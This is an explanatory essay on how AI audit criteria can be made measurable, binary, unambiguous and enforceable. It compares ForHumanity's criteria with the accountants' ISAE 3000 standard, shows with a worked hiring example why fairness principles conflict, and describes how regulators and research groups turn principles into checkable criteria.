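# Properties that make AI audit criteria precise and enforceable

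## What an audit criterion is and which properties are asked of it

An audit is an independent examination that compares a subject with stated criteria and reports the result to people who rely on it. Accountants have long examined company accounts in this way. Since the late 2010s, a growing number of researchers and lawmakers have wanted similar audits of artificial intelligence, in which an outsider would examine, for example, a program that ranks job applicants and report whether it meets a written list of requirements. A requirement on that list is an audit criterion if an auditor can decide from evidence whether the auditee (the organisation under audit) has fulfilled it. "AI should be fair" is not an audit criterion because it doesn't specify how to test for fairness.

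A restaurant inspection has all three parties and all four elements of an audit. Suppose a town requires a restaurant to keep its refrigerator at 5 °C or colder, and sends an inspector who has no business ties to the restaurant. The inspector is the auditor, the restaurant is the auditee, and the diners who look for a certificate in the window are the people who rely on the report. The audit's subject is the refrigerator, its criterion is the 5 °C rule, its evidence is the thermometer reading, and its conclusion is the word "compliant" or "non-compliant" on the certificate.

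Any of the four can go wrong. The thermometer may read two degrees low, or the owner may show the inspector the only refrigerator that works. A bad criterion is a different problem because good evidence cannot make up for it. If the rule were "keep food fresh", an inspector with an accurate reading of 6 °C would have no limit to compare it with.

Even the subject of an audit takes some work to define when it is an AI system. Under the *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) from ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts audit criteria, the auditee and the auditor define the subject by contract. The auditee supplies a diagram of where personal data enters and leaves the system, and justifies in writing why it has excluded any neighbouring system.

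### Six properties

Proponents of independent AI audits want a criterion to be measurable, implementable, binary, unambiguous, open and based on consensus.

A measurable criterion refers to something an auditor can observe, count or find in a document. An implementable criterion requires something the auditee can do. A rule that no food may ever spoil is not implementable, however clear its wording. A binary criterion has only two possible results, compliant and non-compliant. An unambiguous criterion is one that competent readers interpret the same way, so the refrigerator rule must specify whether 5 °C is the temperature of the air or of the food.

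Openness means that anyone can read the criterion and, in the stronger version, comment on the draft. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, ForHumanity's founder, Ryan Carrier, argues that open rules let auditors work in nearly the same way every year, let auditees build their systems to comply from the start, and let the public know what a pass means. He concedes that publishing the rules also helps dishonest companies evade them. Consensus means that the people with a stake in the rule have broadly agreed to it. For the refrigerator, these would include cooks, doctors and diners.

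These properties are distinct but easy to confuse. "The kitchen is clean, yes or no" is binary but ambiguous. A temperature can be measured to a tenth of a degree, but the question becomes binary only when someone sets a limit. Whether a rule is open or rests on consensus depends on how people wrote and published it, so nobody can tell from its text alone.

### Where the list comes from

Most of the list goes back to ForHumanity, which Ryan Carrier founded in 2016 after 25 years in finance. In the Pondering AI interview *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, Carrier contrasts risk management in finance with the technology industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. ForHumanity first wrote about auditing AI in 2017. It modelled its programme on financial auditing and named it Independent Audit of AI Systems.

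By February 2019, *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation* (Carrier, 2019) had set out the central idea by defining "auditable" as binary, meaning that a company either complies with an audit rule or does not. If ForHumanity could not write such a rule for a matter, it would leave that matter out of the audit. For the many grey areas Carrier expected, drafters could break a question into smaller yes-or-no questions, or they could require the company to disclose what it does, since whether it has disclosed something is a yes-or-no question. That way, Carrier wrote, "the public can choose which shade of gray they prefer". The weakness of requiring disclosure is that a company can comply by publishing something alarming, and the audit then certifies only that the company published it.

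Two years later, Carrier and Brown (2021) used the same test in *Taxonomy* to separate audit from assurance and assessment. They objected that people were using "audit" for any deep look at an algorithm. In their scheme, an auditor is a certified, independent practitioner who checks the subject against binary third-party rules, which let the auditor determine conclusively whether the subject complies. Assurance is "slightly softer" because it can also use less objective guidelines, such as the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Auditors and assurance providers both work for the public and are liable if they wrongly declare a company compliant. Assessors and consultants work only for the client. They can teach and suggest fixes, but they write no public report and have no comparable liability. By these definitions, Carrier and Brown concluded, most services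 that had examined AI systems so far were assessments or consulting at best.

Only the result has to be binary, not the method of achieving it. Carrier and Brown give the example of a rule that all employees complete a training course. An auditor can check whether every employee completed it, while the company remains free to teach everyone in one room or online by a deadline.

Also in 2021, a wider group of 20 people from universities, NASA, the reinsurer Swiss Re and elsewhere, including Carrier, took up the idea in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021). The paper is mainly concerned with systems that can endanger lives. It proposes turning existing laws, guidelines and best practices into "implementable, measurable, binary" audit rules. The process for writing these rules should be transparent, include stakeholders and run on consensus.

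ForHumanity's wording varies slightly, but it always includes "binary" and "implementable". *Comments of ForHumanity* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021), a response to the US standards agency NIST's request for advice on managing AI risk, defined "auditable" as "binary, measurable, implementable". Two years later, the ForHumanity manual asked for criteria that are binary, implementable and "solution-oriented to the identified risks". ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, a page describing the programme, argues that criteria must also be unambiguous because auditors answer for their reports, so an auditor who faces an ambiguous criterion will play safe and presume non-compliance.

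That prediction is plausible where auditors fear lawsuits more than losing clients. In financial auditing, though, the auditee normally pays the fee, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to interpret an ambiguous rule in the auditee's favor. The argument for clear wording probably still holds, because in either situation the auditor decides the case on something other than the evidence.

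The case for a binary result is weaker for the whole audit than for single criteria. ForHumanity does not let an auditor certify anyone as partially compliant. But *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022), which proposes a benchmark for the accountability of automated decision systems, argues that results on single criteria cannot be reduced to one pass or fail without considering the system's social and legal context. Even ForHumanity's binary answers may require a good deal of interpretation from the auditor. Its manual calls for "sufficient satisfaction" of mandatory criteria, those with the word SHALL, and the certification body determines compliance in its "sole discretion".

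### The accountants' list

The accounting profession set out what makes a criterion fit for use some years before ForHumanity existed. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for professional accountants, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers engagements on subjects other than historical financial information, such as a company's greenhouse-gas emissions. Accountants call this work assurance, because the practitioner's conclusion gives its readers confidence, and they keep "audit" for financial statements. They would therefore call an "AI audit" assurance, whereas Carrier and Brown treat audit as the strictest kind of assurance and define it by its rules.

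Suitable criteria under ISAE 3000 have five characteristics. The definitions of relevance and completeness below follow ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, and the other three follow a guide by Ciferi.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Nearest counterpart on ForHumanity's list |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helps the report's intended users make decisions | None |
| Completeness | Omits no relevant factor that could affect the conclusion | None |
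| Reliability | Allows reasonably consistent evaluation | Measurable |
| Neutrality | Contributes to conclusions free from bias | None, though open drafting serves a similar end |
| Understandability | Contributes to clear conclusions that readers will not interpret in significantly different ways | Unambiguous |

The missing counterparts matter because a set of criteria can omit a serious risk even when each criterion is measurable and binary. A town could write ten such rules for restaurant refrigerators but none against storing raw chicken above salad, and a restaurant that stored it there would still pass. Likewise, criteria for a hiring program could test precisely for bias by sex and leave out disability. The closest ForHumanity comes to closing this gap is the manual's phrase about identified risks, which ties each criterion to a risk, but this covers only risks the drafters have spotted.

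ISAE 3000 does not require a binary result. Its criteria may be rules for calculating an emissions figure, with no threshold that the figure must meet. The phrases "reasonably consistent" and "significantly different" also leave room for the professional judgement that Carrier wanted to remove. The five characteristics do not include implementability or consensus. The standard also requires less openness than ForHumanity does. According to Ciferi, the criteria need only be available to the intended users, who may be a few lenders or a single regulator.

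The two lists of properties can conflict. Carrier's 2019 rule was to leave out whatever resists a yes-or-no answer. An accountant would have to ask whether leaving it out makes the criteria incomplete. If the omitted matter is what readers of the audit report care about most, the same omission can make the criteria satisfy ForHumanity and fail ISAE 3000.

Whether criteria are suitable also depends on who will use the report. ICAEW points out that criteria for a report to a government may not suit a broader group of users. The accountant has to decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the engagement. IRBA's *SAAEPS 1*, guidance from South Africa's audit regulator on sustainability reports, lists suitable criteria among the preconditions for accepting an ISAE 3000 engagement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for predefined criteria in every audit of the most capable AI systems,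 but reports that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set exists.

### The criterion audit

Some writers define AI audits more broadly. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as any independent assessment of a target against "articulated expectations" for the purpose of accountability, and those expectations may be more or less specific. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) allows audits against ethical guidelines as well as standards and regulations. Under these definitions, a journalist who exposes a biased algorithm has carried out an audit, and such work has been valuable. But loose definitions also carry a risk. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate audits can hide problems and give badly designed systems a kind of permission, and it finds no settled understanding of what an "algorithmic audit" is.

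Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, avoid the dispute by calling the narrow kind of audit a criterion audit. They define it as an independent external evaluation in which an auditor uses criteria to determine whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a regulation. The criteria are verifiable or observable conditions, and the system complies only if it satisfies all of them. The criteria must let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence that can be obtained during the audit.

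This last condition is an addition to both older lists. It means that whether a requirement counts as an audit criterion depends partly on what the auditor can access. For example, a criterion about training data may be decidable for an auditor who can inspect the data but not for one who sees only the company's summary. Lam and colleagues write that an auditor can either test the system directly or verify tests that the auditee has run and documented. They prefer verification, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge their own work. Under verification, the criteria have to cover the quality of the auditee's testing as well as its result.

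They add four requirements to their definition: the criteria must be standardised and publicly accessible, the audit must aim to measure compliance or provide assurance, the auditors must be trained and accredited, and the results must be at least partly published. They had already used the framework for audits under New York City's law on hiring tools. Brown is a co-author, and a footnote cites the five ISAE 3000 characteristics, so the paper draws on both traditions.

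### What "enforceable" adds to "precise"

A criterion can be precise without anyone having to obey it. It becomes enforceable when the auditee has a duty to comply, someone can detect a breach, and the breach has a consequence. If a town merely recommends keeping refrigerators at or below 5 °C, the owner of a warmer one has broken no rule. If the limit is mandatory but no inspector visits, nobody finds out about the breach. If the fine is smaller than the price of a new refrigerator, the owner may prefer to pay it. Precision makes a breach easier to detect and harder to dispute, but enforcement doesn't require it, since courts enforce broad duties such as "drive with reasonable care".

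ForHumanity's criteria are not binding by themselves. Auditees "choose to initiate certification", as the ForHumanity manual puts it, and the organisation campaigns for governments to approve its criteria and make audits mandatory. Auditors are responsible for detecting non-compliance. According to the manual, ordinary law reacts after the event and encourages compliance without assuring it, whereas a company that expects an audit has to produce its evidence beforehand.

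Consequences can fall on the auditor or the auditee. Carrier (2021), in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*, makes auditors liable for false assertions of compliance and leaves action against companies that break the law to governments and regulators. The 2019 plan relied more on reputation, giving a company that fell short some time to fix the problems before ForHumanity made its "failure" public. This requires a published result, which many AI audits lack, often because of confidentiality agreements with the client. Lam and colleagues warn that auditing becomes ineffective when neither public pressure nor a regulator gives the auditee a reason to change.

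The size of the consequence matters as well. In the Pondering AI interview, Carrier has heard people dismiss the $1.4 billion that Meta had to pay Texas over biometric data as a cost of doing business. Carrier is certain that compliance would have been cheaper, perhaps a hundredth of that sum, but does not know how much Meta earned from the practice. If Meta earned more than it paid, compliance was the less profitable choice despite a duty, a regulator able to detect the breach and a ten-figure penalty.

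## Why broad ethical principles cannot be audited as they stand

Between about 2016 and 2019, dozens of companies, governments and professional bodies published principles for AI, which are broad statements of value such as "AI should be fair". Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of these documents, including 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harm) in 60, responsibility in 60, and privacy in 47. No principle appears in all of them.

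The counts make the documents look more alike than they are. Jobin and colleagues had to group related words to count them, and their heading "justice and fairness" covers bias, diversity, access to AI and the right to challenge a decision. A document that calls for more varied training data and one that calls for an appeals procedure both count toward the 68, though a company could easily do one without the other. Under transparency, some documents call for disclosure of source code, and others for disclosure of a system's limitations or the sums invested in AI. Few documents define responsibility, and they differ on whether it belongs to developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry. *From What to How* (2019), which compares several well-known sets of principles, calls the consensus among them fragile because the sets have gaps and use slightly different terms, so nobody can be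 sure they mean the same thing.

It is also unclear whom the documents bind. Thirteen of the 84 name no audience, and 24 address only people within the issuer's sphere, such as its employees or members. Jobin and colleagues found no clear answer to who should enforce the principles or which should take priority when two conflict.

### Agreement on words

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that agreement on principles hides disagreement about what they require. People with different interests who want to sign the same document need wording that none of them will reject, and such wording tends to be abstract. A bank, a civil rights group and a software company can all sign "AI should be fair" because each can read its own view into the sentence. They discover their disagreement when someone turns the sentence into a requirement for a particular system.

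Support for a broad principle does not carry over to a specific requirement derived from it. Forty-two countries adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019. If a drafter uses those principles to write a rule that a hiring program must select men and women at equal rates, the countries have not endorsed that rule. The drafter has to justify it separately. Mittelstadt makes this point about every step from a principle to a technical requirement.

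Fairness and dignity are examples of what the philosopher W. B. Gallie, in the 1950s, called essentially contested concepts. People can rationally and sincerely hold conflicting views of them because they interpret them through different political and philosophical beliefs, and more facts won't settle the disagreement. Suppose a hospital has one kidney for three patients. One has waited longest, one is closest to death, and one would live longest with the transplant. The doctors may agree on every medical fact and still disagree about which patient has the fairest claim. A dispute over whether a refrigerator should be at 5 °C or 4 °C is easier to settle because evidence about bacteria can change people's minds.

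Doctors work with contested principles every day, so such principles can still be useful. Mittelstadt attributes this to medicine's shared aim (the patient's health), long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal penalties for negligence. AI development in 2019 had none of these to a comparable degree. The legal gap has since narrowed. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts specific duties on the developers of some general-purpose models. But using the word "fair" in a new law does not settle the dispute over what it means.

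Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of professional codes of ethics, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Most of this evidence comes from outside computing, but it gives little reason to expect that publishing AI principles changes much by itself.

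### Four obstacles

Four things can stop an auditor from deciding whether a company has complied with a principle, and careful drafting does not remove all of them.

Broad principles often leave out details an auditor needs. "AI should be fair" does not specify which system to examine, what test to run or what result counts as a pass. Facebook's civil rights audit, which the company commissioned in 2018, ran into this problem. The auditors' 89-page final report described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Yet the audit had followed no predetermined standard, and the German Marshall Fund concludes that any definition of success or failure was arbitrary. Although the report was informative, readers could not tell whether Facebook had passed. Drafters can fix this by adding a subject, a test and a pass mark to the principle.

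Contested terms are harder to deal with, because a drafter who defines one takes a side. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, ask that anyone who measures a contested concept state which understanding of it they have chosen. People who favor another definition will still object, but readers can see what passing the audit means.

Principles also conflict with one another. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while people who want privacy want more control over their data. An auditor who tests a hiring program for ethnic bias needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which the company may have chosen not to collect in order to protect their privacy. The auditor could guess ethnicity from names, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that such guesses are likely to cause harms of their own. A company audited against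 both principles could fail one by following the other. To prevent this, someone has to rank the principles or set limits on each, and Mittelstadt notes that no universally accepted ranking exists.

Finally, any measure captures a concept only in part. Nobody can observe a patient's need for care or a teacher's ability directly, so people measure something related and assume that the two are correlated. Jacobs and Wallach describe programs that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The programs predicted what each patient would cost, assuming that the patients who cost the most need the most care. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than other patients with the same needs, and one program selected a group that was only 18% Black. An auditor could have confirmed that this program predicted costs accurately without helping the patients it missed.

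Some measures are also unstable. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their students' test results. He would have failed a criterion of "at least 50" the first year and passed it the second, though his teaching had probably changed very little.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity, meaning how well a measure captures what it is intended to measure, is always a matter of degree. This is hard to reconcile with ForHumanity's binary criteria. An auditor can answer yes or no to "Is the average error in predicted cost below 5%?", but "Does predicted cost capture need?" can only be answered by degree, so someone has to address it before the audit.

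### One hiring program and several verdicts

Suppose a company uses a program to screen 200 job applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Fifty applicants in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. In both groups, the program accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
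| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 16 |
| All accepted | 50 | 32 |
| Share of accepted who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

An auditor now has to decide whether the company has complied with "be fair". The company passes if fairness means equal error rates, because the program wrongly rejects 20% of the qualified and wrongly accepts 20% of the unqualified in each group. It fails if fairness means equal selection rates, because the program accepts 50% of group A and 32% of group B. The ratio of those rates is 0.64, well below the four-fifths that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The company also fails if fairness means that an acceptance is equally reliable in both groups, because 80% of those accepted from group A are qualified but only 50% of those accepted from group B are.

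All these tests compare groups. Someone who cares about individuals might ask whether the program treats similar people similarly, and it doesn't, even within a group. It rejects 14 qualified people and accepts 26 unqualified ones, so it can reject a qualified applicant while accepting an unqualified one from the same group.

The company cannot solve the problem by adjusting the program, because improving one measure of fairness worsens another. To equalise the selection rates, it could accept 50 people from group B. Even if these included all 20 qualified applicants, the other 30 would have to come from the 80 unqualified ones, an acceptance rate of 37.5%, against 20% in group A. The error rates would no longer match, and the share of qualified people among those accepted from group B would fall to 40%. The company could instead raise that share to 80% by accepting the 16 qualified people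 it accepts now and only 4 unqualified ones. It would then accept 20 people from group B, and the ratio of selection rates would drop from 0.64 to 0.40.

A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people the program accepts, and *f* the share of unqualified people it accepts. The selection rate is

*f* + (*t* − *f*) × *p*,

which is 0.2 + 0.6*p* in the example. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the selection rates can match only when *t* equals *f*, which means that the program accepts unqualified people as readily as qualified ones. The odds that an accepted person is qualified are

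(*t* / *f*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

These odds are 4 × 1, or 4 to 1, in group A and 4 × ¼, or 1 to 1, in group B. If the groups have equal error rates, their odds can match only if they also have equal shares of qualified people, except in extreme cases such as a program that never accepts an unqualified person.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that equal error rates conflict with equal reliability in tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give each person a score instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. First, in every group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should turn out to be positive cases, and likewise for other scores. Second, positive cases should have the same average score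 in every group. Third, negative cases should also have the same average score in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal shares of positive cases or the program predicts perfectly, and they can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those two situations.

The results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a dispute about values that the two sides argued in mathematical terms, which made it harder for defendants and other affected people to take part. The way COMPAS measures reoffending was also a problem. It counts a new arrest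 within two years as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests.

An auditor can still check any one of these fairness measures, and the conflict between them is small when the groups are similar. If group B had 45 qualified applicants instead of 20, the program would select 50% of group A and 47% of group B, and the shares of qualified people among those accepted would be 80% and 77%. A criterion that allowed small differences could then include all of the group measures. When the groups differ a great deal, the drafters have to choose among the measures. A set of criteria that required equality on all of them would not be implementable, because no useful program could satisfy it. Even a perfect program, which accepted all the qualified applicants and nobody else, would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B in the original example.

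Fairness is also the principle that researchers have done the most to measure. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) drew on 63 publications about the seven principles that an EU expert group set out in 2019. It found a range of established metrics for fairness but much less for the other six, which include transparency, accountability, and societal and environmental well-being. For some of those, it could offer only starting points for evaluation. An auditor therefore has too many fairness tests to choose from and may have no test for societal well-being.

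### When a broad duty is the better choice

Lawmakers still write broad requirements, and cost is one good reason. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes a precise rule from a broad duty by when someone decides what the law requires. With a speed limit, lawmakers decide what is too fast before anyone drives, whereas with a duty to drive with reasonable care, a court decides after the crash. (Kaplow, like other legal theorists, calls the broad duty a "standard", which is unrelated to the technical standards published by bodies such as ISO.) The rule costs more to write because somebody has to work out the answer in advance, while the duty costs more to apply because somebody has to work it out again in each case.

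A precise rule saves money when cases are frequent and alike. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule for hiring programs costs $500,000 to write and $1,000 to apply in each audit, while a broad duty costs $50,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. The precise rule then costs less in total if there are more than 50 audits.

| Number of audits | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the duty |
|---|---|---|
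| 10 | $510,000 | $150,000 |
| 50 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| 200 | $700,000 | $2,050,000 |

The rule breaks even after 50 audits, which is the extra cost of writing it ($450,000) divided by the saving per audit ($9,000). If hiring programs came in five kinds and each needed its own $500,000 rule, the break-even point would rise to about 272 audits. If technical change forced the drafters to rewrite a single rule every year, it would take at least 56 audits a year to justify each rewrite.

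A precise rule has other advantages over a broad duty. A company under a broad duty has to predict how an auditor or court will interpret it. If each company spends $20,000 on legal advice to do this, the break-even point for a single rule falls to 16 audits. A duty that takes the cost of precautions into account also gives the company a reason to exaggerate that cost, which outsiders find hard to check. Lawmakers don't pay for most of the interpretation, so they may choose broad wording too often. ACUS, a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has generally favoured precision and has urged agencies from the parole commission to banking regulators to state their policies more clearly in advance.

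Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. "No faster than 70 miles per hour" is simple, and a table of limits for every combination of road, vehicle and weather is complex, but lawmakers set both in advance. A poor fit therefore does not by itself mean that lawmakers should replace a rule with a duty, because the rule may need more detail instead.

More detail has drawbacks, though. In 1983 the legal scholar Colin Diver distinguished three aspects of a rule's precision: transparency (its words have a clear and accepted meaning), accessibility (people can apply it without much trouble) and congruence (it fits its purpose). Diver's example was the US rule that airline pilots must retire at a fixed age, then 60. Anyone can understand the rule and apply it with a birth certificate, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and does not ground an unfit pilot of 50. A ban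 on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk" fits the purpose better, but people would keep arguing about what is unreasonable. A long table of medical readings could be both clear and a good fit, but only a specialist could apply it.

Like a retirement age, a requirement of equal selection rates is easy to check, but it fits only one understanding of fairness. None of the six properties that proponents want audit criteria to have guarantees congruence, the fit between a criterion and its purpose, although a good consensus process might reveal a bad fit.

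Broad principles can also be useful inside a company. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that AI principles are vague but proposes using them as a "North Star" for internal audits, in which staff examine how a system might fall short of the company's declared principles before it is released. Such an audit may find a danger that no rule anticipated. It helps managers decide what to fix, but an outsider would have trouble using it to compare two companies.

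### The choice for frontier AI

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues apply this debate to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. They treat rules and principles as the ends of a spectrum and propose choosing a point on it for each requirement. A requirement can be more specific when people understand the risk, know what behaviour reduces it and need legal certainty. Regulators can give a company more freedom to interpret a requirement when its incentives match their goals.

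Specific rules suit restaurant refrigerators because the danger is familiar, cold storage reduces it, and thousands of restaurants need to know what to buy. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues judged in 2024 that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices were still new. They recommend that lawmakers begin with broad duties, such as reducing risks to "an acceptable level", and have regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies comply. They also say that regulators should urgently build up their own expertise, and that the approach should probably become more rule-based as good practices emerge. They think some specific rules are already possible, for example on the categories of information that developers must report about their models, but that requirements to prevent misuse or screen training data should stay abstract for now.

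Kaplow's arithmetic gives broad principles some support. There were only a handful of frontier developers in 2024, so the cost of constantly rewriting a rule would be spread over few audits. But the arithmetic leaves out the size of the harm, which would far outweigh the savings on drafting if a vague duty let even one dangerous model through.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice, and say that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. Besides the two about risks and safety practices, they assume that developers are best placed to invent safety measures, have incentives that diverge from the public interest, and can cope with legal uncertainty. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are still better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules.

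Schuett and colleagues admit that divergent incentives could be a reason to prefer either broad duties or precise rules. A company that wants to cut corners can interpret a broad duty in its own favour, but it can also look for loopholes in a precise rule, as Volkswagen did when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests.

The assumption that regulators can judge safety evidence is probably the most important one for auditors. A developer might submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, and the regulator would decide whether the argument holds. This may well be easier than writing the rules, but the regulator still has the difficult task of determining whether the evidence measures the right thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that AI evaluation practice has paid limited attention to validity. *Neither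 Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine the now common practice of having language models grade other models' output. Immature measurement is a reason to delay precise rules, since a rule built on a bad test would lock the mistake in, but it is also a reason to doubt that regulators can judge a safety case well without such rules.

Regulation does not always develop from broad duties to precise rules. US nuclear regulators started with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and while many people considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues caution that the parallel with AI is imperfect because nuclear technology came out of the military, so the early regulators knew more than the industry did, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

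Auditors can have specific criteria even under a broad law if more detailed rules supplement it. A statute can require AI to be safe, an agency's regulation can name the risks, and a technical standard can specify the tests. For frontier AI, however, Schuett and colleagues would keep even most technical standards fairly abstract at first. Auditors would then have to rely heavily on what each company had written for itself, and Schuett and colleagues do propose audits that verify whether developers have followed their own safety policies.

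Such audits can give false comfort even when their criteria are precise. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles privacy cases, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment, and the German Marshall Fund notes that these assessments measure the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against it during the same period, some suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Schuett and colleagues propose letting regulators correct a company's policies when they fall short of the broad duty, but regulators can use that power well only if they recognise a weak policy.

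## Turning a principle into a criterion, step by step

European data protection regulators have some experience recognising weak criteria. Article 42 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets companies apply for certification of how they handle personal data, but a regulator has to approve the criteria first. *Certification criteria assessment* (2021), a consultation draft from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, explains how to judge such criteria.

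The EDPB distinguishes a criterion from its objective. "Privacy by design shall be implemented" is only an objective, because it doesn't specify what an auditor should expect to find. One criterion for it would require developers to test new software on anonymised or dummy data, and to use pseudonymised data (in which codes replace names) only under stated conditions. An auditor can check this, but it covers only a small part of privacy by design.

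### The steps

The drafter chooses a value, then names the subject and the person responsible. ForHumanity's *UK GDPR*, which describes a certification scheme for the British version of the GDPR, argues that requiring "the organisation" to comply leaves it unclear who has the authority to act and lets people shift blame afterwards.

The next step is to state one observable condition. The EDPB wants auditors to check each criterion by itself, so that a company that fails one knows what to fix. "Staff are trained and can stop the program" contains two conditions, and a company that failed it would not know which one it had missed.

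The drafter also lists the acceptable evidence. Otherwise one auditor may inspect the site while another only reads paperwork, which the EDPB considers unacceptable. Each of ForHumanity's criteria specifies a type of evidence, such as a contract, an internal log, a public document or a physical test. The auditor may ask for stronger evidence than that, but may not accept weaker evidence. A high-level policy does not count as proof that anyone follows it.

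The next step is to write the pass condition. The EDPB gives "A suitable encryption scheme should be used" as an example of a bad criterion because every auditor would have to decide what is suitable. It advises against words like "effectively" for the same reason.

Finally, the drafter tries the criterion on real cases. In the UK, the national accreditation body requires the owner of a certification scheme to show that the scheme has passed a testing period, and the data protection regulator recommends testing it with several volunteer organisations.

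The EDPB criticises a sample criterion that misses some of these steps. The criterion requires a company to demonstrate that it has a procedure to "effectively implement" people's requests to correct their personal data, and to keep records of those requests. The EDPB objects that this mostly repeats the law and omits some of its requirements, such as acting without delay. An auditor also can't tell whether to check that the records are well formed or that they match what happened to the data. A better draft might read: "For every correction request in the past 12 months, the head of customer records corrected the data or sent a refusal with reasons within one month." The auditor would compare the requests with the database and the letters, and would fail the company for a single late reply.

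A well-drafted criterion can still lead to a bad result. The EDPB expects cases in which a company follows a criterion exactly and the auditor still doubts that the outcome is lawful. The auditor should then record the doubt in the report, so that the company cannot claim ignorance later.

### Two published methods

The EDPB's drafters start from a law. A drafter who has only a list of values can use the VCIO model. It comes from *From Principles to Practice* (2020) by the AI Ethics Impact Group, a group of German researchers led by an engineering association and the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation.

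VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value such as transparency guides people's actions, and a criterion defines when those actions fulfill or violate the value. People usually can't observe directly whether a criterion is met, so VCIO adds indicators, which are signs that it is. The observables are the possible findings for each indicator, ranked from best to worst.

The group splits transparency into three criteria and twelve indicators. One criterion is disclosure of the data's origin, and one of its indicators is the question "Is the data's origin documented?" The best observable for this indicator is comprehensive logging of all training and operating data. Logging by an intermediary, such as the data supplier, ranks lower, and no logging ranks lowest. A VCIO criterion is therefore still too general to audit, and the closest equivalent to an audit criterion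 is an indicator with a minimum observable.

No level follows from the previous one by logic alone, so people have to make a new decision each time. The group's example is a lake whose users all want good water quality. People who drink the water want less phosphate in it than people who fish there, because very little phosphate is bad for the fish. Drinkers and fishers would accept the same laboratory result but disagree about whether the water passed.

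VCIO grades a system on each of six values, and the proposed label displays the grades much like the energy label on a refrigerator. The grades run from A to G, according to HLRS, Stuttgart's supercomputing centre. A regulator could turn them into a pass-or-fail test by setting a minimum grade. The group suggests basing that minimum on how much harm a system could cause and how much people depend on its decisions. The observables would need more work first, because auditors would have to decide for themselves how much logging counts as "comprehensive". The group concedes that its tables are not detailed enough for direct use.

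Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis starts from a particular application and its risks. Its AI Assessment Catalog, in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the assessment first establishes how much protection the application needs, then divides the dimension into risk areas. Reliability has five, including robustness and intercepting errors.

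For each risk area, a risk analysis leads to objectives, which lead to criteria for achieving them. Measures come only after the criteria and can concern the data, the AI component, the software and organisation around it, or its daily operation. The assessor judges each risk area, summarises each dimension, and then weighs the dimensions together.

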